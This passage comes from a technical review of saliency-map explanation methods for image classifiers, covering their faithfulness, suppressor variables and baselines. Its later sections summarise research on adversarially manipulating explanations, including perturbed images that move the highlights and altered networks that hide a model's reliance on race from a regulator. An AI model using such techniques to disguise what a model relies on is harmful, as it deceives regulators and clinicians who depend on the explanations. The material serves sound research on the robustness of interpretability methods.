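where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The correct value is zero. These are some of the results, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
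| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Three other relatives of Grad-CAM scored between 20.8 and 32.7. A uniform map would score 49, because the dead zone is 24% of the picture and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. Eigen-CAM therefore did no better than a uniform map. Grad-CAM did much better. Its score of 22.7 means that only about 5% of the summed squares lay in the dead zone, because 0.227 squared is about 0.05. But the spread was large, so some pictures fared much worse than the average, and few viewers would question a false highlight on a second animal.

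The cause is the averaging that gives each activation map a single weight. A 2 by 2 map with a gradient of 2 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere gets a weight of 0.5 throughout, although the score depends on the top left cell alone. If that cell has the value 1 and the bottom right cell the value 4, Grad-CAM gives

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

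The brightest cell is now one that has no effect on the score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error is to be expected in a simpler network before training. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and a single linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero. The filters and the other weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. According to their Theorem 1, if there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

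$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert .$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the activation maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the picture that the cell responds to. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it has the same form in the upper and lower halves of the picture. Grad-CAM therefore tends to highlight any part of the picture that isn't black, whether or not the network can use it.

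The expectation is an average over many random networks. Before the final ReLU, the sum at any cell is as likely to be negative as positive, because the random weights are symmetric around zero. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive, but a particular cell in the lower half would be blank in about half of these networks. The theorem applies only before training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from the experiments.

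HiResCAM, a variant by Draelos and Carin, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. In the 2 by 2 example, it gives 2 in the top left and 0 everywhere else. It scored zero in the experiments for the same reason, but it made the opposite error of leaving out pixels that influenced the score. Its maps were blank over 61% of each picture, although the network could use all but 24%. Pixels in the strip between influenced the score through cells higher up. A cell's position on the grid only roughly indicates where its evidence came from, whatever weights are used.

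The effect of Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients depends on the architecture. Many later networks, including ResNet-50, average each activation map over all its cells before the last layer weights it. The class score then has the same derivative at every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing at the last convolutional layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave extending their theory to such networks for future work. A method can pass other tests and still highlight pixels that the network ignores. Grad-CAM passes the best-known check that randomises a network's weights, as they note in their 2025 summary, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

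### Pixels that cancel noise

A network can also make good use of a pixel that, taken alone, says nothing about the class. Suppose pixel A lies on an object and pixel B on the background beside it. Let $s$ be the brightness of the object itself, which determines the class, and let $n$ be the lighting, which affects both pixels equally and has nothing to do with the class. Then

$$A = s + n, \qquad B = n, \qquad \text{score} = A - B = s.$$

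The network subtracts the background and recovers $s$ exactly. If $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, pixels A and B have values 4 and 3 and derivatives 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives them scores of 4 and −3. Software that ignores the sign would draw B three quarters as bright as A. In much stronger light, with $n = 99$, the scores would be 100 and −99, although the object and the prediction would be the same.

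Statisticians call B a *suppressor variable*. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014, in work on linear models of brain recordings. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from essentially this example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a medical one. A model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and use a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A map could then highlight both regions, and a physician might conclude that the disease involves both.

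The map is faithful because the output depends on B. If B rises by 1, the score falls by 1. The error is to assume, as readers of these maps usually do, that a highlighted pixel is evidence for the class.

A shortcut such as the copyright tag may be highlighted in the same way as B, but the tag predicts the label in the training photographs, and the classifier would be more trustworthy without it. B does not predict the label, yet the network cannot classify the pictures correctly without it. Suppose $s$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the lighting is 3. Without B, the score would be 4 or 2, both positive, so a network that decides by the sign would give every picture the same label. Someone who mistook the highlighted background for a shortcut and trained the network to avoid it would ruin a sound classifier.

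*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out a related problem with explanations that list the changes needed to obtain a different label. The list may include suppressors, and changing those does not change the actual object being classified. For example, darkening the background may change the network's label from "horse" to "cow", but the animal in the field stays the same.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what many methods do in a more general version of the example, where the noise in A has standard deviation $s_1$, the noise in B has standard deviation $s_2$, and the correlation between them is $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

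$$\frac{w_B}{w_A} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

B gets no weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. If A is three times as noisy as B and the correlation is 0.8, B's weight is 2.4 times as large as A's, so looking only at the highest scores does not help. The plain gradient marks B, and so do LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that alter the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, and SHAP averages the effect of each feature over many combinations of the others. Even the standard test of faithfulness, which deletes features to see how much the prediction worsens, counts B as important.

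The methods that gave B a score of zero also used the statistics of the training data. Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the pixel and the model's output,

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big).$$

In the example, the output is $s$. Pixel A rises and falls with $s$, while pixel B varies independently of it, so A gets a positive score and B gets zero. Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in 2018 with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

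B is arguably evidence once A is known. If A is 4, the object could be bright in moderate light ($s = 1$, $n = 3$) or dark in strong light ($s = -1$, $n = 5$), and B determines which. Wilming and colleagues exclude this by definition, since they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class on its own. Many people assume the same when they see a highlight, but a faithful map shows what the output depended on. A map that left B dark would not show that the prediction would fail if somebody cropped out the background.

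*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem with a wide range of methods in simulated data, but cautioned that its extent in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. Varying light is common in photographs, so networks probably use such pixels at least sometimes. Nobody knows how much of a typical map they account for.

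### A benchmark with known shapes

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) studied the problem in nonlinear networks by creating pictures in which they knew exactly which pixels mattered. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, a T or an L. The background is white noise, where every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels vary together; or a photograph from ImageNet. There are 40,000 pictures for each of the twelve combinations of four tasks and three kinds of background. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape then carries information about the noise inside it.

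The researchers trained three kinds of model. These are the average test accuracies of the convolutional network:

| Task | What decides the class | White noise | Smoothed noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left or L at bottom right | 90.1% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same, with the shape multiplied into the background | 100.0% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Moved and rotated | T or L anywhere, at any right angle | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
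| XOR | Whether T and L are both bright or both dark, or differ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the linear task, the network did better with smoothed noise than with white noise, even though Clark and colleagues had made the shapes fainter relative to the background (a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03). This fits the theory, since a network can use neighbouring pixels to subtract smooth noise but not white noise.

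They then tested sixteen methods, using only pictures that all the models suited to the task had labelled correctly. One of their measures was the share of a map's total score that fell on the shapes. The maps were usually worse with smoothed noise than with white noise, most clearly when the shapes could move and rotate. They also included four controls that don't use the network, such as a Laplace filter, which marks edges. With smoothed noise, this filter beat nearly all the methods in the XOR task and in the task with moving shapes. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task but not in most of the others. Models with similar accuracy often produced quite different maps.

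The edge filter uses no information about any network, so its maps cannot be faithful to one. It scores well because a sharp shape on a smooth background has clear edges. A high score therefore means that a map finds the shapes. A method may score low because it misidentified what the network used, or because it correctly highlighted pixels the network used to cancel noise. Clark and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop with smoothed noise to suppressors, but their measures cannot show which explanation applies to an individual map. They also warn that the shapes in the moving task stand out far more than objects in real photographs usually do.

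The XOR task also exposes a problem with the definition of importance. Each pixel of the T is bright in half the pictures of each class. On its own, it has no more association with the class than pixel B does, yet nobody would call the T irrelevant. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting as important the features that they linked to the class when they constructed the data, but nobody has a list of such features for real photographs.

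Gjølbye and colleagues have since proposed a remedy called PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near one picture with a weighted sum of image regions, as LIME does. It then takes training pictures that resemble this one and measures how well each region can be predicted from the weighted sum. Regions that vary with the output get high scores, and regions that only cancel noise get low ones. They report that PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on the XAI-TRIS pictures they used. The method needs the training data, enough similar pictures and a division into regions that works for all of them. Because it is designed to leave out suppressors, it is better suited to finding where the evidence lies than to finding what would break the prediction. Haufe is an author of all three of these papers from 2023 and 2025, which means that much of the evidence on suppressors in image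 models comes from a small group of researchers.

### Where zero lies

The scores from gradient times input depend on which shade is stored as zero. One program may store pixels as numbers from 0 to 1, so that black is zero, while another subtracts an average first, so that zero is a shade of grey.

Take a single pixel with the value 1 and a network that multiplies it by 2. The score is 2, and so is gradient times input. Now add 5 to every input and correct the network's bias so that its answers stay the same:

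$$2 \times 1 + 0 = 2, \qquad 2 \times 6 - 10 = 2.$$

The two networks give the same prediction for every picture, but gradient times input rises from 2 to 12. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues studied this kind of shift in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2019). According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues' summary of the result, many methods give incorrect scores when a constant shift of the input leaves the prediction unchanged.

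The shift does not affect every map. In the example, the derivative is 2 with and without the shift, so the gradient map is the same. If the first layer corrects for the shift, including in the padding at the borders, all later activations are the same too, and so is the Grad-CAM map.

The obvious reply is that some methods are supposed to depend on a point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method that divides a prediction among the pixels needs such a baseline, whether or not anyone states it. Common choices are a picture of zeros, the average picture, a sample from the training data or a blurred copy. Integrated Gradients makes the choice explicit. It works like Expected Gradients, the method used on the X-rays, but compares the picture $x$ with a single baseline picture $x'$. For a weighted sum this comes to

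$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

With a baseline of 0, the pixel in the example gets $2 \times (1 - 0) = 2$. After the shift, the baseline shade has the value 5, so the pixel still gets $2 \times (6 - 5) = 2$. The contradiction appears only if the baseline is left at 0 after the shift, when 0 represents a different shade.

This argument supports methods that state their baseline, but it does little to justify leaving the choice to the software. A black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, so the map of a black dog may be darkest on the dog. A white baseline would reverse this. Both maps are correct for their baselines, but a viewer who sees only the colours cannot tell which baseline was used.

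The right baseline can keep Integrated Gradients from marking suppressors. In the example with A and B, a picture taken in the same light without the object has the value 3 at both pixels. With that picture as the baseline, A gets $1 \times (4-3) = 1$ and B gets $-1 \times (3-3) = 0$, which is what Haufe and colleagues wanted. Wilming and colleagues claim that Integrated Gradients marks the suppressor whatever the baseline, but they rely on a formula with squared pixel values that does not follow from the method's definition. They do mention that Kindermans and colleagues obtained Haufe's covariance solution for linear models similarly, by using an estimate of the noise as the reference point in another method. In practice, a picture of the same scene without the object is seldom available.

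### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side where the image shows an evenly coloured surface. The gradient measures only how the network's score responds to a tiny change in a pixel, and the score can have many small fluctuations that matter only at that scale.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with a sine wave. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to a function changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its derivative by as much as $\epsilon m$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the value changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative can change by as much as 10. Two networks could therefore give practically the same answers and have completely different gradient maps.

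In real networks, the ReLU has an effect similar to that of a sine wave. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A slight change to the picture can switch some of the network's many ReLUs on or off, which makes the derivative jump even though the score hardly changes. Neighbouring pixels also affect the score through different combinations of filters and ReLUs, so their derivatives can differ even if the pixels have the same colour. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the loss depends on the network's answers and does not penalise steep slopes.

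Using the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score does not solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this gradient is close to zero when the prediction is confident, so random effects left over from training can easily dominate it.

A speckled map is still faithful in the narrow sense that each value is the true derivative at that pixel, but it gives little information about the effect of changes large enough for a person to see. Averaging the maps of several slightly altered copies of the picture removes much of the speckle, though what remains may still be wrong.

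### Changing the gradients but not the probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret also found a more basic problem, which would exist even if the score had no ripples. The softmax function depends only on the differences between the class scores. If one adds the same quantity $g(x)$ to all of them, it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(S_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c .$$

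The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of $g$. If $g$ is 100 times the value of the bottom-left pixel, every picture gets the same probabilities as before, but the gradient map for every class lights up in that corner. Since $g$ can be any function with a derivative, the map can show almost any pattern. The map still accurately describes the class score, but most people want an explanation of the label, which the score alone does not determine.

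Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects because a class score reflects how typical a picture is of its class, as well as helping to separate the classes. One can treat $\exp(S_c(x))$ as an unscaled probability of finding the picture $x$ among pictures of class $c$. The gradient then shows which changes would make a picture of a dog more typical of dogs. Fur might be bright on such a map because dogs have fur, even if it did not help distinguish them from cats.

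To test this, they trained an eighteen-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. The ordinary network reached 78.0% accuracy. The second had an extra loss term that made its scores better reflect the typical appearance of each class (72.2%), the third had a term with the opposite effect (74.9%), and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients (76.6%). They then took the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked lowest, replaced them with the average colour, and measured how well the network still performed. The maps of the second and fourth networks were best at identifying pixels the network didn't need, and those of the third were worst.

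The second and fourth networks might just have been better at coping with damaged pictures, so Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the ordinary network alone. The maps from the second and fourth networks again did better than the ordinary network's own maps, which is odd because they were made to explain other networks. Srinivas and Fleuret take this as support for their idea that the maps depend on how well a network has captured the appearance of the classes. Alternatively, all four networks may have used similar pixels, and the ordinary network's own gradients may have been too noisy to show them.

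They advise practitioners to avoid maps based on gradients of the class score, or to use them only with networks trained like the second or fourth. This would rule out Grad-CAM as well as the gradient map. The advice is rather broad for experiments on tiny photographs, and ordinary training does not deliberately add a function $g$. But ordinary training does not prevent one either, because cross-entropy is the same with any $g$.

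A less drastic solution is to explain the difference between two scores, such as dog minus cat. Anything added equally to both scores cancels, so the choice of $g$ cannot alter the map. The map then explains only why the network scored "dog" higher than "cat", and it can still be noisy.

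## Adversarial changes that alter the map and keep the prediction

The small fluctuations in a class score that make gradient maps look speckled also let someone deliberately change a map by altering the photograph imperceptibly.

Most research on adversarial images is about changes that make a network mislabel an image, an error that a viewer may notice. If only the saliency map changes, the viewer can't tell from the label that anything is wrong.

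An adversarial change of this kind must keep the predicted class the same while making the saliency map very different. Researchers also limit how much the pixels may change, because otherwise they could meet both conditions by swapping the image for a different one of the same class.

### Moving the highlights on ordinary photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had labelled correctly. They made maps with the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces the differences between a picture and a reference picture back through the layers. One kind of change to the photographs lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, a second pushed the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, and a third moved the highlights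 to a chosen region. In a photograph correctly labelled "trailer truck", the third kind moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck in the maps from all three methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the maps before and after each change using the rank correlation of all the scores and the overlap between the thousand highest-ranked pixels. None of the changes altered a predicted label, and the network's confidence stayed about the same. As a control, the team also moved every pixel up or down at random by the maximum amount allowed. With a maximum of 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, even these random changes reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods, and the deliberate changes had a much larger effect.

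The maps changed less than the 30% overlap suggests. A 224 by 224 picture has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top thousand. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the random changes hardly affected the overall shape of the maps, so the overlap partly measures speckle that a viewer would overlook. How far the centre of mass moved best matched what people see as a different map, and the changes designed to move it produced the most visible differences. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

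Influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training photographs affected it most, have the same weakness. In one test, a slight change to a picture of a sunflower raised the network's confidence that it was a sunflower, but the training photographs rated most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried the harder task of making an image's map match a target chosen in advance while keeping the network's whole output nearly constant. They tested six methods on VGG-16: the gradient map, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. For each method they ran 100 tests on randomly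 chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs, altering one photograph to try to give it the other's map. In one case, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. In another demonstration, the target was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

The new maps closely resembled their targets on all three measures Dombrowski and colleagues used (correlation, squared error and structural similarity). The altered photographs also closely resembled the originals. No predicted label changed, and the median distance between the old and new class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. Gradient maps gave comparable results on three other networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

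They drew the pairs at random, so these successes were not hand-picked. But they did not restrict the tests to correctly labelled photographs, so the results of Ghorbani and colleagues are a closer example of a right label with a wrong map. PatternAttribution, which was designed to ignore pixels that only cancel noise, was as easy to manipulate as the other methods. Neither group tested Grad-CAM. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) have since moved the heat maps of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, although the versions they used are vision transformers, not convolutional networks. The shift was weaker on Flickr30k, one of their three photograph collections, where the overlap between the top regions before and after was 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 on the other two.

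### Why the gradient can turn while the score stays level

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their results with geometry. On a hiking map, a contour line joins places of equal height, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to it. Where the line is nearly straight, a hiker can follow it a long way and the steepest direction hardly changes. Where it bends sharply around a spur, a few steps along it can swing that direction from north to east, even though the hiker stays at the same height.

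All the pictures with the same class score form a surface in a high-dimensional space, and the gradient of the score at each picture is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply near a photograph, a short step along it keeps the score the same but changes the direction of the gradient, and so changes the gradient map.

Many small changes to an image leave the classifier's scores almost unchanged. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can be raised or lowered. For very small changes, holding one score constant rules out only one independent direction of change, and holding all thousand ImageNet scores constant rules out at most a thousand. This doesn't prove that the remaining directions alter the map, but it explains why having to keep the prediction the same restricts an attacker so little.

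A function of two inputs, with a sine ripple like the one Srinivas and Fleuret used, shows the effect in numbers:

$$f(u,v) = u + 0.01\,\sin(1000v).$$

Its derivative with respect to $u$ is always 1, and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $10\cos(1000v)$. Let $u$ be 1.

| $v$ | $f$ | Gradient in $u$ | Gradient in $v$ | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 | $v$ |
| 0.00157 | 1.01 | 1 | about 0 | $u$ |

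Moving $v$ by less than 0.002 raises $f$ by only 0.01, but the gradient in $v$ falls from 10 to almost zero, and the leading feature switches from $v$ to $u$. Lowering $u$ by 0.01 at the same time would cancel the rise in $f$, and the gradient would still turn by about 84 degrees.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on such turns. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which does not affect the ranking of the pixels. For two nearby pictures $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

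$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the pictures along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. A circle of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$. Somebody who walks one metre around a circle turns by about 0.06 degrees if the radius is 1,000 metres, and by 57 degrees if it is one metre. The distance along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between two pictures, so pictures that look almost identical can be far apart along it.

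The second half of the formula relates the curvature to the network. $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ measures how abruptly the network's units switch on. The theorem covers networks in which a smooth curve replaces the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The second derivative of this curve at zero is $\beta/4$, so a larger $\beta$ means a sharper bend. As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches the ReLU, and the upper limit on the turn grows without end. For an ordinary ReLU network, the formula therefore gives no protection at all. The surfaces of equal score in such a network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the gradient jumps wherever a step crosses a kink. (Smoothing the kinks is the basis of a defence that Dombrowski and colleagues propose.)

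Even for smooth functions, the limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the strongest curvature is 10,000 and the distance along the level curve is about 0.01, so the formula allows two arrows of length 1 to differ by about 100, although they can never differ by more than 2. Strong curvature makes a large turn possible, but the evidence that large turns occur in trained networks comes from the experiments. The theorem also applies only to the gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues expected a similar result for methods like layer-wise relevance propagation but had not proved it.

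Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of pixels affects how easily a map can be manipulated. Their example is a simple network that takes one weighted sum of the pixels and applies a curved function to it. Suppose all the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum changes by 0.01 in a picture of 100 pixels and by 0.22 in a picture of 50,000. The larger change moves the sum further along the curve, where the slope may be quite different. This fits their finding that small CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to manipulate than ImageNet photographs.

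In that simple network, a change that alters the map also alters the score, but deeper networks are different. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a two-layer network, the direction that most affects the map need not be the one that most affects the score. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and describe them as orthogonal, or at right angles.

### Is the altered map false?

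For a gradient map, the software computes the gradient correctly both before and after the adversarial change, even though the map changes and the prediction does not. In the example, the derivative in $v$ is 10 at the first point and almost 0 at the second. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since each map describes the network at a different picture. They conclude that the network is fragile and caution against calling the methods broken.

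The argument also depends on the assumption that a network reaches the same label in the same way for two nearly identical pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption. But a slight change to the picture can switch some ReLUs on or off, so the network may reach the same label through a different calculation.

Even with this assumption, the argument would show only that at least one of the two maps is wrong, and it could be the original, even though nobody had altered the picture. In the example, the map before the change is the more misleading one. It scores $v$ ten times as high as $u$, although moving $v$ can never change $f$ by more than 0.02, while moving $u$ can change it by any amount. The map after the change puts $u$ first. Moving the highlights from a truck to a cloud probably doesn't improve a map, but an experiment that uses the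 original map as its reference measures how far the map moved, and gives little evidence of whether the original was faithful.

The reply that the software calculated the map correctly is less convincing for some methods than for those based on derivatives. A derivative is a property of the network, and anyone can check it by changing a pixel slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the pixels using rules its designers chose, so a correct calculation means only that the software followed those rules.

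In a workshop paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. They think a single saliency map may be too brittle and give a false sense of understanding, so one should look at how the model behaves on nearby pictures. This is compatible with what Ghorbani and colleagues say. A derivative can be correct and still describe too small a neighbourhood to be useful. Averaging the derivative in $v$ over a whole ripple gives zero, which reflects much better how little $v$ matters.

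Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that the disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Some people want to know only how a model turned an input into an output, while others want the explanation to reveal real patterns in the world, such as which signs in an X-ray go with a disease. Hancox-Li argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns. One reason is that measurements have limited precision, so an explanation should not change completely within the margin of error. Another is that similar things in the world tend to have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems.

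Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that robustness may matter less to someone who is only debugging a model. Hancox-Li accepts this if debugging means checking that the model's mathematics works as expected. Robustness still matters for improving the model, because a developer who wants to choose better inputs or collect more useful data needs to know which patterns are real.

Hancox-Li's main examples are LIME and Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), and one of the objections to them is weaker for gradient maps. Hancox-Li says that if LIME's simple models for two neighbouring inputs conflict, nobody can check the original model to see which one describes it better. This check is possible for a gradient because it is computed from the network itself. The objection about real patterns still applies. Two photographs that look identical show the same dog, so a map that is supposed to show which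 parts of the animal mark it as a dog should be the same for both.

The altered map may therefore correctly describe the network's sensitivity at one exact picture and still be wrong about dogs. In medicine, it often matters most whether the map is right about the subject of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician who uses the highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans of the same tissue look identical but have different regions highlighted, the map is a poor guide for the biopsy, however accurate the derivatives are.

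### A wrong label with a reassuring map

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) mainly studies the reverse case, where the network gives a wrong label and the map looks as it did before. It hardly fits the category of spurious pixels, for which Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim cited it, so its relevance here is that it shows an attacker can control the label and the map separately.

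Some researchers had hoped that people could use saliency maps to catch adversarial pictures. When someone alters a picture only to fool the classifier, the map often looks abnormal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fool the classifier while keeping the map normal. They assumed that the attacker had complete access to the network and the saliency method.

The experiment used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. It tested four kinds of map, which were the gradient map; CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM; MASK, which looks for a small region whose replacement lowers the probability of the label; and RTS, which trains a second network to predict the map directly. After the attack, the networks gave the attacker's chosen wrong label in 96 to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The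 average overlap between the maps before and after the attack was above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS, where 1 means the highlighted regions are identical.

In a further test on ResNet-50, they chose the wrong label at random and, independently, a random rectangle or circle as the target for the map. These are the average differences per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Altered map compared with the original map | Altered map compared with the target |
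|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The CAM maps ended up very close to the target and far from the original, while the gradient maps were only somewhat closer to the target than to the original. The paper's term "arbitrary" control therefore fits some methods better than others.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because each saliency method describes only part of what the network does, so an attacker has to keep only that part looking normal. In support of this, they found that a picture prepared for one method rarely produced a convincing map with another. Comparing several methods might therefore expose an attack, though an attacker who expected this could try to fool all of them.

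Zhang, Wang and colleagues also give a reason why it should be difficult to change the label without changing an Integrated Gradients map. The map's scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its output for the baseline. If the original photograph is used as the baseline for the altered one, a large change in the output requires large scores somewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat the total size of these scores as a stand-in for the change in the map. But this reasoning does not rule out a large change in the map when the label stays the same. If the output does not change, the scores only have to add up to zero, and large positive and negative scores can cancel.

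### Networks altered to mislead

A person who controls the network can alter it instead of the pictures. Heo, Joo and Moon did this to VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). On the ImageNet validation set, the altered networks lost about 2% in top-1 accuracy and about 1% in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. A loss this small would be hard to notice without the original network for comparison.

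Altering the network made the maps misleading across the whole validation set, whereas an attacker who alters pictures would have to prepare each one separately to achieve this. Some of the altered networks produced maps that highlighted the frame of the picture whatever it showed. On 10,000 validation photographs, 82 to 97% of the Grad-CAM maps met Heo and colleagues' criterion for this, depending on the network. Their figures only partly support their claim that networks altered to mislead one method also mislead others. When they altered VGG-19 to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame, only 5.8% of the maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation met the criterion.

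Such changes can leave accuracy almost the same because accuracy depends only on the network's answers. In an extreme example, Srinivas and Fleuret added the function $g$ to every class score, which did not change accuracy at all.

Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race and, instead of correcting it, changes the network so that the explanation hides this from a regulator. When they tried this on real income data, the altered classifier had essentially the same accuracy, but the explanation no longer gave much importance to race and sex. They describe this as disguising the bias. The similar accuracy makes that plausible but does not prove it, because the altered classifier might have stopped using those features. A regulator who saw only the explanation could not tell whether the developer had removed the reliance on race or hidden it.

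### Medical images and cases outside research

Researchers have also made subtle changes to chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection that steered the saliency maps towards a chosen pattern without changing the network's predictions. Such a change could direct a radiologist to a healthy part of the lung even when the network's diagnosis is right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their reverse case on a competition-winning network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven categories, with a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. The network mislabeled the altered pictures, but for all four methods, the maps of these pictures had an average overlap of more than 0.62 with the maps of the originals. The maps looked the same to the researchers, who did not ask dermatologists whether they would have affected a diagnosis.

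None of these papers documents a manipulated map outside research, and the biopsy and regulator examples are hypothetical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a level of access to the network that an outsider may not have. They consider this access realistic, but left the study of attackers without it for later work. A developer has full access and may have a motive to make an explanation look acceptable.

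A developer might not even need to alter anything. Hancox-Li points out that many models can fit the same data about equally well and have quite different explanations. In one dataset on repeat offending, models that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. An organisation could pick the model whose explanation was most likely to please its customers or a regulator. The explanation would be accurate for that model, but nobody outside the organisation would know that equally good models had less welcome explanations.

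## Why a stable map need not be a correct one

Most defences against manipulated maps aim for stability, meaning that small changes to the image cause only small changes to the map. A saliency method $M$ is stable around a picture $x$ if

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

for every nearby picture $x'$, with a small value of $L$. The number $L$ is the most the map can change per unit of change in the picture.

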